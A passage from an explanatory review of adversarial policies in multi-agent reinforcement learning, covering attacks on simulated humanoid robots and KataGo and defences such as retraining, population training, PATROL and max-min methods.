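which grows in proportion to $n$ if the weights are of similar size. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, so in this model the opponent has 1.6 times as much influence over a humanoid. That seems a modest difference given how much worse the adversaries did against ants.

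The difference in stability could easily matter more, since the same bad command may topple a two-legged humanoid and only make an ant wobble.

The original Sumo rules allow draws, which further complicates later studies. *Imitating Opponent to Win* compares three attacks under those rules. The last row shows its own method.

| Opponent | Sumo Humans: wins | Wins or draws | Sumo Ants: wins | Wins or draws |
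|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7% | 7% | 39% | 56% |
| Basic adversary | 22% | 61% | 10% | 41% |
| Adversary's reward minus victim's | 36% | 77% | 2% | 81% |
| With predictions of the victim | 72% | 87% | 3% | 80% |

If draws count as well as wins, the last two attacks do about as well against ants as against humanoids, although the ants look almost immune by wins alone. Draws are much easier to get than wins in Sumo Ants, so the adversaries ended up aiming for them, according to the paper. The later win rates therefore add little support for Gleave and colleagues' hypothesis. This doesn't affect their own comparison, which used different rules.

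Czempin and Gleave ran a better test by changing the number of inputs without changing the bodies. In their game, Simple Push, two players move on a flat surface with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target and tries to stay near it. The aggressor doesn't know, but tries to get close to the target while keeping the defender away. The basic attack failed in this game.

Czempin and Gleave then added a message channel. At each step, a player sends one of $n$ tokens, and the other player's network receives it as a list of $n$ numbers, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. Messages don't affect movement or score, so an ideal policy would ignore them. They tried channels of 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens, and report that attacks failed with fewer than 25 tokens and succeeded with 50 or more, which leaves the result at 25 unclear.

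This is the best evidence that extra inputs can create a weakness, and stability can't explain it. But a larger channel also gives the victim less practice with each token. If training opponents used 50 tokens equally often, the victim would see each one on 2% of steps, and if they favoured a few, some of the others would rarely appear. The attack may therefore depend more on inputs the victim rarely saw in training than on the number of inputs.

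The victim's role also mattered. With the same 50-token channel, adversaries playing the defender scored almost twice as much as a normal defender by 25 million steps, while adversaries playing the aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match a normal aggressor. Czempin and Gleave suggest that a defender can mislead an aggressor because the aggressor has to watch it to work out which landmark is the target. A defender already knows the target, so it has less reason to pay attention to its opponent. A victim's need for information from its opponent may therefore matter as much as the size of the channel.

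In a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, adversaries overtook the victims on average after fewer than 15 million steps of training, while the victims had trained for 25 million. But the results varied widely, and some of the five self-play victims resisted attack. All five had the same inputs and training method, so chance differences between training runs can make a policy much easier or harder to exploit. The three Sumo Humans victims also differed a lot in how often they lost to their adversaries.

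Giving an opponent more inputs to manipulate probably makes attacks easier, but the number of inputs is a poor guide to whether a particular policy is safe. In Lanctot and colleagues' version of Laser Tag, a player's view consists of $21 \times 20 \times 3 = 1{,}260$ numbers, but the opponent and its light beam take up only a small part of it. By contrast, two coordinates were enough to freeze Lim and Soh's robots.

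The size of the game may also matter. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker that removes some of a poker player's actions. The attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. An ordinary opponent can't remove actions, so this result is only loosely related to the robot attacks.

### Whether stronger play closes the gap

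*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that the simulated humanoids performed below human level. They may have been vulnerable simply because they were weak players, in which case better training would solve the problem without any special defence.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) tested this idea on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

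The adversary trained against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving to stronger ones as it improved. Its search used KataGo's own network to supply KataGo's replies, so it could query the network in any position, but it had no access to the weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary wins | Games |
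|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search clearly helps, although the last two results come from so few games that the difference between them could be chance. It isn't a practical defence, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so this is another cycle, and here all the players can meet directly. The cycle includes a very strong player, even though other researchers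 had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

KataGo's training history also shows how self-play can remove one weakness and leave another. An adversary trained against an early version did badly against later versions, but an attack that worked on the latest version did badly against the early one. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own vulnerabilities.

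The evidence that self-play causes the weakness is less strong. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, to check whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. At 65,536 visits, the new program still lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little and settle into a local equilibrium. They also say the cause could be deep learning more generally, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

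The Go result shows that a policy can be far better than any human against normal opponents and still lose to a weak player trained to beat it. A robot policy's high win rate in ordinary matches is therefore not good evidence that it is robust. The result also makes it less likely that the humanoids were vulnerable only because they were poor players.

The KataGo result is much weaker evidence about whether a more skilled humanoid would fall over when its opponent lies down. A Go program doesn't have to keep its balance and chooses each move from a limited set, whereas Wang and colleagues note that small changes in a simulated robot's actions can be enough to make it lose. KataGo also misjudges a recognisable pattern of stones, while the runner responds badly to an opponent's pose. A robot that was better at recovering from a stumble might stay upright despite many of the bad commands that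 make these humanoids fall, even if its network still produced them.

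## Retraining a policy against opponents that beat it

Stronger play doesn't remove the weakness, so the obvious remedy is to train the runner against the blocker that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass. They froze the adversary and fine-tuned the runner, resuming training from its existing weights with the same PPO settings they had used for the adversaries.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

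One copy of the runner trained only against the adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%, but this runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. (The paper gives the original win rates as 87% and 48% here and as 86% and 47% elsewhere.)

Training weights states by how often the policy visits them, and games against the adversary contain few states with a standing blocker, so the policy would be expected to forget how to handle those states.

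Gleave and colleagues trained another copy of the runner against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. This runner also held the adversary to a win rate of around 10%, and it kept most of its ordinary skill, with the normal blocker winning 57% of games against it, up from 48%.

That is a good trade if the runner meets this adversary often enough. Mixed training prevents about 77 losses in every 100 games against the adversary and adds about 9 in every 100 against the normal blocker. The runner therefore comes out ahead if the adversary appears in more than roughly one game in ten. Mixed training also beats the earlier idea of choosing at random between the normal and masked runners, which would win about 43% of games against either blocker. The fine-tuned runner wins the same 43% against the normal blocker but about 90% against the adversary. (These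 comparisons are arithmetic from the reported win rates.)

It isn't clear why the retrained runner still does slightly worse at the ordinary game. Gleave and colleagues think the original runner relied on useful but easily manipulated features. If so, relying on them less would make the runner safer but slightly weaker in ordinary play. But the drop could also be leftover forgetting, in which case longer mixed training might remove it.

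Another way to limit forgetting is to penalize the policy for moving too far from its original behavior. Czempin and Gleave describe a method for driving policies, Adversarially Robust Control, that does this while training against a group of adversarial vehicles.

A developer could also keep a separate policy for each known opponent and switch to the right one during a game, so that new training doesn't overwrite earlier learning. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) found a problem with this in a pursuit game. Each stored policy had learned to beat one type of opponent from the start of a game. In one test, the correct policy took over only when the opponent's type was revealed partway through the game. If the reveal came late enough, this approach did worse than switching among the stored policies throughout the game. The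 paper's explanation is that by then the game may have reached states that the correct policy hadn't trained on. A runner that switched policies after its first stumble could have the same problem.

### A new adversary that trips the runner

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the original attack on both fine-tuned runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner, so there is no sign that retraining made the runners less exploitable.

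The new adversaries, however, win by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary made the runner fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning does protect against attacks that rely on confusing the victim, and that the attacker had to resort to physical interference.

This is arguably progress. A blocker is supposed to get in the runner's way, and tripping over an obstacle is a more ordinary failure than collapsing at the sight of a distant opponent. An attacker that needs contact also has to get close. The new adversaries beat the original runner too, so tripping would have worked from the start. Adversarial training may have produced this tactic only once the easier one stopped working.

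However, a blocker lying on the ground should be easy to avoid, so the fine-tuned runner may still be responding badly to what it observes. Hiding the new adversary from the runner, as in the masking experiment, would test this. If the runner started winning again, its responses to the adversary would still be part of the problem. If it kept tripping, the result would be harder to interpret, because a runner that can't observe an obstacle can't step over it.

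Gleave and colleagues ran only one round of this retraining. They recommended scaling it up by continually adding new opponents to a pool and training for long periods against each fixed opponent, so that the two sides don't settle into a local equilibrium.

### Training against many opponents at once

Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler form of population-based training. They trained one policy, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents with the same network design and goal. The opponents differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. The opponents trained while the protagonist was fixed, then the protagonist trained against all of them while they were fixed, and so on. With $n = 1$, this is essentially self-play.

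They expected this to help because a future attacker will probably learn in much the same way as the training opponents, so its policy is likely to resemble one of theirs. If the opponents are varied enough, learning a generally sound policy may also be easier for the protagonist than learning a separate trick for each one.

The method takes a lot of computation because each of the $n$ opponents trains for as many steps as the protagonist, which makes the total $n + 1$ times the protagonist's training. Czempin and Gleave gave each opponent this much training partly because earlier work with populations of force disturbances had found little benefit from larger populations, and they suspected that splitting a fixed amount of training among the opponents was one reason.

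They generally trained five victims in each setting and attacked each victim with three newly trained adversaries. The victims trained for 25 million steps and the adversaries for up to 50 million.

In Laser Tag, they tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Larger populations generally delayed the point at which the adversary began to outscore the victim, although the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. At $n = 80$, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as the victim had trained for, or nearly 50 million. (The paper's wording could also mean twice as many as an adversary needs against a self-play victim, which would be less than 30 million.)

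Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to overtake self-play victims, so 81 times as much training for the defence made the attack perhaps two to four times longer. The protagonist and its 80 opponents trained for about 2 billion steps in total, and even a 50-million-step attack is only 2.5% of that.

Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the average adversary got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the attack. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play victim is less stable. This would do little to protect a defender, since an attacker can save the best version of its adversary and stop training.

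The population made the results more consistent than they were with self-play. That is useful, but a developer with enough computation to train 81 policies could instead train many self-play policies, attack each one and keep the one that is hardest to beat. Comparing the two approaches with the same amount of computation would be worthwhile.

Population training worked better in Simple Push, with much smaller drawbacks. The protagonist was the aggressor, the easier role to attack, and the players had the 50-token message channel. By 25 million steps, adversaries scored almost twice as much as a normal defender against self-play victims, but only about as much as a normal defender against population-trained victims. To outperform a normal defender against population-trained victims, adversaries needed at least as much training as the victim, and their advantage was still small after 50 million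 steps.

Two opponents were enough, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, or that a little variety is enough to handle the message channel. The second explanation seems plausible, since two opponents with different messaging habits would make it harder for the victim to rely on any particular token.

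Neither of these games has humanoid players, and a bad command can't make a player fall over in either. Czempin and Gleave leave open how large a population a more complex game would need, though they expect this to depend more on the number of broad strategies than on the size of the state space. If a humanoid runner needed 80 opponents, and each policy trained for as long as the original victims, training would take roughly 55 to 110 billion steps in total.

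Different random seeds might also provide too little variety. Normal humanoid players from different seeds all learned to stand, helped by small rewards for standing early in training. Eighty blockers trained that way might all stand too, unless some trained against a fixed runner long enough to discover that lying down works better.

### Nine rounds of retraining in Go

Tseng and colleagues tested repeated retraining on a much larger scale, using KataGo. The program's developers had already begun defending it against the ring-capturing attack. From December 2022, they started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions like those the attack produces.

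The resulting program defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues later beat the December 2023 version with two more adversaries. One used the ring attack again, and the other used a new attack that got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The developers added positions from both to the training data, which largely stopped them, but a new adversary then beat the updated program.

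Tseng and colleagues also tried their own defence, alternating between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

| KataGo version | Search per move | Opponent | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
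| Developers' version, May 2024 | 4,096 visits | Ring adversary already covered in its training | 3% |
| Developers' version, May 2024 | 4,096 visits | New adversary | 75% |
| Developers' version, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | The same new adversary | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 visits | Ninth adversary, trained after the last defence round | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 visits | Ninth adversary | 42% |
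| After nine rounds | 512 visits | Separately trained adversary | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 visits | Separately trained adversary | 4% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 visits | KataGo before the nine rounds | 66% |

Defending against a fixed attack took little compute. The nine rounds of defence used 282 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), while the nine rounds of attack used 5,114, or 18 times as much. With a modest amount of search, each retrained KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but the retraining didn't protect it well against the next adversary.

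The separately trained adversary is a stricter test because it had no access to the KataGo versions from the first eight rounds. It started from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, but it still learned one, and its total training used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. Its poor result at 4,096 visits suggests that the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searches more, although the ninth adversary shows that strong attacks were still possible.

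Retraining also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, even though most of its training games were still self-play. The final version lost 66% of games to the version it started from when both used the same amount of search. Mixed fine-tuning had a similar side effect on the runner.

All nine adversaries captured rings, but the group of stones inside varied in size and shape. Tseng and colleagues say these differences barely matter to a human player, who could use much the same defence against all nine. KataGo evidently learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea.

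This makes the change of tactic in You Shall Not Pass a little less reassuring. Fine-tuning may have trained the runner to handle the first adversary's particular poses, and a longer search might find other poses that disrupt it without any contact. One round of retraining is not enough to tell whether this is the case. Peng and colleagues also report that simple retraining did not protect victims against their neutral adversaries.

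### Opponent variety for drones and boxing robots

More recent work has applied varied opponents to robots with continuous movements. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, trained one small drone to catch another. Over 13 generations, each new policy trained with PPO against a pool of frozen earlier opponents. Their preferred method chose opponent $j$ with probability

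$$p_j \;=\; \frac{0.7}{N} + 0.3\,\frac{c_j^2}{\sum_k c_k^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of entries in the pool and $c_j$ is the share of games the current policy fails to win against opponent $j$. The first term keeps every opponent in use, which limits forgetting, and the second favours the hardest ones. For example, if a policy always lost to one of ten opponents and lost 10% of games to each of the others, it would play about 35% of its training games against the hardest and 7% against each of the rest.

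Each method's score was the lower of its two win rates, as pursuer and as evader, against the final policies of the other methods. The preferred method scored 0.59, choosing opponents uniformly from the pool scored 0.40, and training only against the latest opponent scored 0.27. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because no method faced its own policies, so the strongest method had easier opponents than the weakest did.

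The preferred method also developed a weakness against an evader that hovered. The pool grouped hovering, circling and figure-eight flight into one entry with one difficulty score. Once the pursuer could catch the moving evaders, it got less practice against the hovering one. Giving hovering its own entry fixed the problem in three further training runs. This is good evidence that a policy can get too little practice against an opponent even when that opponent is in the pool.

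In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to box and then ran the policies on real Unitree G1 robots. With the same controls, a boxer trained against random past opponents won 62% of bouts against one trained only against the latest opponent. The full method also trains a network to imitate each boxer's past behavior, so its opponent faces a mixture of old and new tactics. A boxer trained with the full method won 69% of bouts against the first boxer and 76% against the second.

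These results are encouraging for ordinary play, and the drones also worked outside the simulator. But Sánchez Roncero and colleagues and Yin and colleagues tested their policies against existing opponents rather than training a new adversary against a finished policy. *DiffFP* (2025) makes the same criticism of the earlier practice of sampling past opponents in continuous control. The original runner had also trained against past opponents, so a policy's good record against varied opponents is weak evidence of how it would do against one trained to beat it.

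In the video game Street Fighter, the new PPO opponents in *Reinforcement Learning* reached a 94% success rate from either side of the screen against policies trained with League, a method that uses a population of opponents.

### Attacking the defended policy afresh

A defended policy therefore needs a new attack, trained against its final weights. If $K$ is the set of opponents already known, then for any policy $\pi_1$,

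$$\min_{\pi_2 \in K} V(\pi_1, \pi_2) \;\ge\; \min_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The left side is the policy's worst result against known opponents, and the right side is its worst result against any opponent. Retraining directly improves the left side because the policy practises against members of $K$, but it may do nothing for the right side. Testing only against known opponents can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is, but never less robust.

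Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning against their stronger adversaries also protected victims from weaker ones, but, as Czempin and Gleave point out, they did not attack the retrained victims again. By contrast, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trains policies for four simulated control tasks, then freezes them and trains a new adversary against them. It reports results over five random seeds.

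A new attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the Go experiment, the new adversaries did poorly, so KataGo seemed to have become much more robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on a mediocre strategy. Two of them had also trained relatively briefly.

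It is therefore safer to run several attacks from different starting points, report how much training each one used, and keep the best version of each adversary. The attack method matters too. Czempin and Gleave used only the basic PPO attack. When researchers compared attacks on the same victims, later methods usually won more often than basic PPO, so a stronger attacker might need fewer steps to beat the population-trained policies than Czempin and Gleave's results suggest.

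## Training against the worst possible opponent

Instead of retraining a policy against known adversaries, other methods try to improve its worst result against any opponent at all. If $V$ is the victim's expected total reward, they try to solve

$$\max_{\pi_\nu}\;\min_{\pi_\alpha}\; V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

The minimum is taken over opponents and the maximum over victims, so the solution is the victim that does best against its own worst opponent. This victim has the lowest possible exploitability. In a zero-sum game, the victim's policy in any Nash equilibrium is a solution. Liu and colleagues point out that a full equilibrium is more than a defender needs, because it also makes the attacker's policy unexploitable.

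### Why training both players together can go in circles

Matching pennies shows why this problem is harder than it looks. Two players each show heads or tails, and the victim scores 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Suppose the victim shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent with probability $q$. With $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$, the victim's expected score is $V = xy$. The victim's safest choice is to show heads half the time ($x = 0$), which guarantees an expected score of 0.

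One natural approach is to retrain each player fully against the other in turn. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail in a game where the victim wins by matching the opponent's coin. If the victim favours tails, the opponent learns to show only heads. The victim then learns to show only heads, the opponent switches to tails, the victim follows, and the cycle repeats. Every round of retraining succeeds, but some opponent can always beat the victim in every game. Guo and colleagues also tried ten rounds of this retraining in You Shall Not Pass, Pong and StarCraft II, and the policies never settled.

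Smaller steps don't solve the problem. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with step size $\eta$, then

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x,$$

and each update multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$. The players therefore spiral away from the equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$, a victim that starts at 70% heads against an evenly mixing opponent completes one circuit in about 63 steps, by which time it shows heads about 77% of the time.

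Now suppose the opponent finds its best reply before each of the victim's steps. If $x$ is positive, the best reply is $y = -1$, so the victim's next step reduces $x$ by 0.1. The victim gets from 70% heads to 50% in four steps and then stays between 45% and 55%. (These figures are calculated from the update rules.)

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in rock-paper-scissors. Gradient steps and full best replies both failed to reach low exploitability, whether the players updated simultaneously or in turn. Only a victim that took small steps against its current worst opponent brought its exploitability close to zero.

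### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play, an older method from game theory, deals with cycling by averaging over it. Each player repeatedly chooses its best reply to the average of the other's past choices. In matching pennies, the players keep switching between heads and tails, but their long-run averages approach half and half. A player that picks one of its past choices at random therefore ends up close to the equilibrium.

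Finding a best reply for a robot can take a whole training run, so practical versions use approximations. For example, Yin and colleagues trained boxing humanoids with a neural-network version of fictitious play.

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the paper that also contains their Laser Tag experiments, use the same idea more selectively. The method keeps a pool of policies for each player and works in rounds:

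1. Play the pools against each other and record the average result for every pair.
2. Calculate how each player should mix its existing policies, for example by finding the equilibrium of that table of results.
3. Train a new policy for each player against the other's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pools and repeat until they no longer improve on the mixtures.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the first addition is paper. Paper is then the best choice in the pool, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture on average.

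Training against mixtures greatly reduced the Laser Tag players' dependence on their training partners. But a humanoid game has far more than three possible strategies, and each policy added to the mixture requires another training run, which may miss a better policy. Liu and colleagues note that these population methods have worked well in practice but lack guarantees about how long they take.

### Finding the worst opponent, or keeping close to it

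Liu and colleagues propose two algorithms that don't need a growing pool. The min-oracle algorithm works as in the matching pennies example. It holds the victim fixed, finds the opponent that minimises the victim's reward, and takes one gradient step on the victim against that opponent. It then discards that opponent and finds the worst opponent for the updated victim. At the end, it picks one of the victim's versions at random, favouring those from steps with a larger learning rate.

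Finding the worst opponent is easy in a small card game but takes a lot of computation for a robot. Gleave and colleagues' attack took 20 million steps, so running a search of that length for each of 1,000 updates to the victim would take 20 billion steps.

The two-timescale algorithm avoids these searches. It updates both players at every step but gives the opponent a much larger learning rate, so the opponent can adapt before the victim changes much. This is meant to keep the opponent close to the worst possible one throughout training.

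Matching pennies also shows how good this approximation is. Let $\eta_\nu$ and $\eta_\alpha$ be the learning rates of the victim and the opponent. When both are small, $\eta_\alpha x^2 + \eta_\nu y^2$ stays almost constant as the players circle. Since $y$ must stay between −1 and 1, the victim ends up within about $\sqrt{\eta_\nu/\eta_\alpha}$ of $x = 0$. That distance is about 0.1 if the opponent learns 100 times as fast as the victim, and about 0.01 if it learns 10,000 times as fast. The players may still circle, but the victim stays much closer to its safest policy.

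Both algorithms can also train a policy against an attacker with a limited budget by considering only the opponents that the budget allows. A budget of 1 gives the attacker full control, which is the original problem.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Liu and colleagues prove that both algorithms can bring the victim's average exploitability over training to within any chosen error $\delta$ of its minimum. The number of updates needed grows polynomially in $1/\delta$, the number of states, the number of actions and the effective length of the game. This is a strong result because gradient methods can usually get stuck in a local optimum in problems like this.

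Training can still be slow. For the two-timescale algorithm, the theorem uses a learning rate proportional to $\delta^8$ for the victim and $\delta^4$ for the opponent, where $\delta$ is the allowed error. Halving $\delta$ therefore makes the victim's steps 256 times smaller and the opponent's 16 times smaller.

The theorem applies only to games with finitely many states and actions. The policies must store a separate probability for every action in every state, which Liu and colleagues call direct parameterisation. The game must also have a bounded mismatch coefficient, which limits how much more often play can visit a state than start in it.

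Write $\rho(s)$ for the probability that a game starts in state $s$ and $d(s)$ for the state visitation distribution. The coefficient is based on the largest value of

$$\frac{d(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

over all states. To calculate it, one pairs every possible victim with a worst opponent and every possible opponent with a best victim. If several replies are equally good, the one that gives the smallest ratio counts. The coefficient is the largest ratio across all these pairings. For example, if one game in 1,000 starts in a certain state but a pairing spends 10% of its play there, the ratio for that state is 100.

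This condition matters because training corrects a policy's behavior in a state in proportion to how often the policy visits that state. Starting in a state counts as a visit, so $d(s)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ whatever the players do. The policy therefore gets some training in every state where games sometimes start. If games never start in important states, a policy may stop improving because its games no longer reach the states where it is weak.

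The humanoid games badly fail this condition. Both robots in You Shall Not Pass start on their feet, but the adversarial blocker spends most of the game on the floor. Starting some training games with a fallen blocker would help. KataGo's developers did something similar when they started some self-play games from positions like those in the ring-capturing attack. However, someone would have to know which states to include, and originally nobody knew.

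The proof does not cover neural networks that control robots, because joint angles and commands vary continuously and a network shares its weights across all states. Dividing each of a humanoid's 17 commands into ten levels would make the number of actions finite, but there would be $10^{17}$ of them, so a bound that grows with that number would be useless in practice. The theorem is a reason to try the method on robots, but only experiments can show that it works.

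### Results in Kuhn Poker and RoboSumo

Liu and colleagues first tested both algorithms in Kuhn Poker, a two-player game with three cards, where a computer can find the worst opponent exactly by searching every possible course of play. The min-oracle algorithm learned fastest, reached the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. The two-timescale algorithm came close when the opponent's learning rate was large enough, and it did better than training with equal rates. The policies were small neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

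The RoboSumo experiment, a wrestling game between many-legged robots, compared the two-timescale algorithm with self-play, fictitious play and training with equal learning rates. Each method trained for 30 million steps. The victims were then frozen, and new PPO attackers trained against them for 20 million steps, with attack budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The attackers did worst against the two-timescale victims at all three budgets. Equal learning rates produced large swings in the victim's score during training, as the matching pennies example would suggest.

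The next table shows how the attacker's score depends on the budget the victim trained for. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Defence for budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Defence for budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Defence for budget 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

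The bottom-right result is especially good. In a fair match between identical bodies, an attacker can always average 0.5 by copying an unexploitable victim's policy, so an attacker that scores only 0.5 has found no weakness to exploit. The test was also fairly demanding, since the attackers trained for two-thirds as long as the victims, a much larger share than in Gleave and colleagues' attack.

Overestimating the attacker's budget weakened the victim's defense, but underestimating it did much more harm. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.3, the victim trained for full control allowed a score of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the victim trained for that budget. The victim trained for a budget of 0.3 allowed a fully controlled opponent to score 0.71.

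These results may not carry over to humanoids, which are easier to topple. Self-play might also have done better with more training, since it ran for only 30 million steps, less than 5% of what the original humanoid players had.

### PATROL and the humanoid games

PATROL, the method in Guo and colleagues' paper of the same name, searches for a Nash equilibrium between the two players. At that equilibrium, no attacker should beat either player's policy more often than the other player's policy does.

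PATROL keeps $K$ policies for each role. In each round, it pairs every policy with the opponent in the pool that the policy currently does worst against, and improves the policy against that opponent with PPO. At the end, it plays all the policies against one another and keeps the strongest for each role. The main experiments used $K = 2$, so the "worst opponent" during training was the harder of two.

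To measure progress, write $\pi_2^v$ for the pool's strongest opponent of $\pi_1$, and $\pi_1^u$ for its strongest opponent of $\pi_2$. The proof follows the gap

$$E \;=\; V(\pi_1^u, \pi_2) - V(\pi_1, \pi_2^v),$$

where $V$ is player 1's expected reward. If these were the strongest of all possible opponents, $E$ would be zero only at an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues argue that with suitable learning rates, each update brings the policies closer to equilibrium until the gap disappears. Their theorem concludes that training approaches an equilibrium up to the error in the estimated value function, which they assume to be smooth.

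The proof extends its result from the pool to all possible opponents by assuming that, with a "reasonable large" $K$, the pool contains the strongest opponent of all. This is its weak point for robots, because there is little reason to believe the assumption holds with two policies per role. In rock-paper-scissors, if every policy in the pool always throws paper, the gap is zero even though scissors would beat them all. PPO would quickly find scissors, but self-play with PPO did not find that a blocker could win by lying down.

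The guaranteed win rate can also be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for one role won only 24% of games against its partner. If the pair is in equilibrium, the weaker role is guaranteed only that 24%.

The experimental results are better than these reservations might suggest. Guo and colleagues tested policies trained by PATROL and by self-play against previously published players for the games, known as zoo agents. The table shows how often the zoo agents won, averaged over four training runs.

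| Game | Zoo player 1 against PATROL | Zoo player 1 against self-play | Zoo player 2 against PATROL | Zoo player 2 against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 13% | 28% | 32% | 38% |
| Kick and Defend | 12% | 52% | 30% | 50% |
| Sumo Humans | 14% | 26% | 21% | 52% |
| Sumo Ants | 24% | 25% | 21% | 22% |

PATROL therefore produced players that were better at ordinary play in the humanoid games, whereas fine-tuning the runner against its adversary made it slightly worse at the ordinary game. Training with PATROL took longer, at 41.5 hours instead of 24 in You Shall Not Pass and 30 instead of 18 in Sumo Humans.

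Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the finished policies, using either the basic PPO attack or Wu and colleagues' method, which rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions. Both attacks won less often against PATROL policies than against self-play policies, although the difference was hard to detect in Sumo Ants, where such attacks rarely work. The new adversaries also stopped behaving strangely, which suggests that strange behavior no longer helped them win.

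The new adversaries won less often on average against PATROL's policies than the policies' own training partners did. Guo and colleagues take this to confirm the guarantee. It also shows that the attacks did not find the worst opponent, since the training partners were already stronger. The results would be more convincing with attacks that start from the partner's weights or use exploration bonuses.

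The difference was smaller with a third attack, which subtracts the victim's reward. On a version of You Shall Not Pass with extra rewards that made it non-zero-sum, PATROL reduced the adversary's win rate by about six percentage points in each role.

In an outside test, Peng and colleagues used PATROL to defend a StarCraft II policy against their own attack. The defended policy won 98% of games without an attack and 82% with one. After they changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, it won only 38%. This shows that robustness against a single opponent may not carry over when more agents join the game. It doesn't contradict PATROL's proof, which covers two-player zero-sum games.

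### When the opponent can ruin the game for everyone

Max-min training makes much less sense when two players are supposed to cooperate. If two robots have to carry a table together, the worst possible partner drops its end. No policy for the other robot can make up for that, so that robot learns nothing useful from the failure.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage because the adversary also ruins its own reward. In their example, the victim has two actions and its partner has three. Two of the partner's actions each work well with a different action by the victim. An ordinary adversary always chooses the third, which makes both players lose a point whatever the victim does.

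They solve this by requiring the partner to be rational, which means its policy must be a best reply to at least one policy the victim could have. This rules out the ruinous third action. If the victim always chooses the same action, the adversary can still choose the action that suits the victim's other action, and the victim can learn from that. The victim's best defence is to choose each action half the time, which earns it at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

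Checking this condition directly would be difficult, so Rational Policy Gradient builds it into training with an extra policy called a manipulator:

1. The partner plays a copy of the game with the manipulator and learns only to increase its own reward.
2. The manipulator estimates how its behavior will change the partner's next few updates, and adjusts itself so that the partner becomes harder for the victim to play with.
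3. The victim trains with the partner in the real game and learns to cope.

The manipulator is needed only during training. The partner is never rewarded for hurting the victim, so training gives it no incentive to wreck the task.

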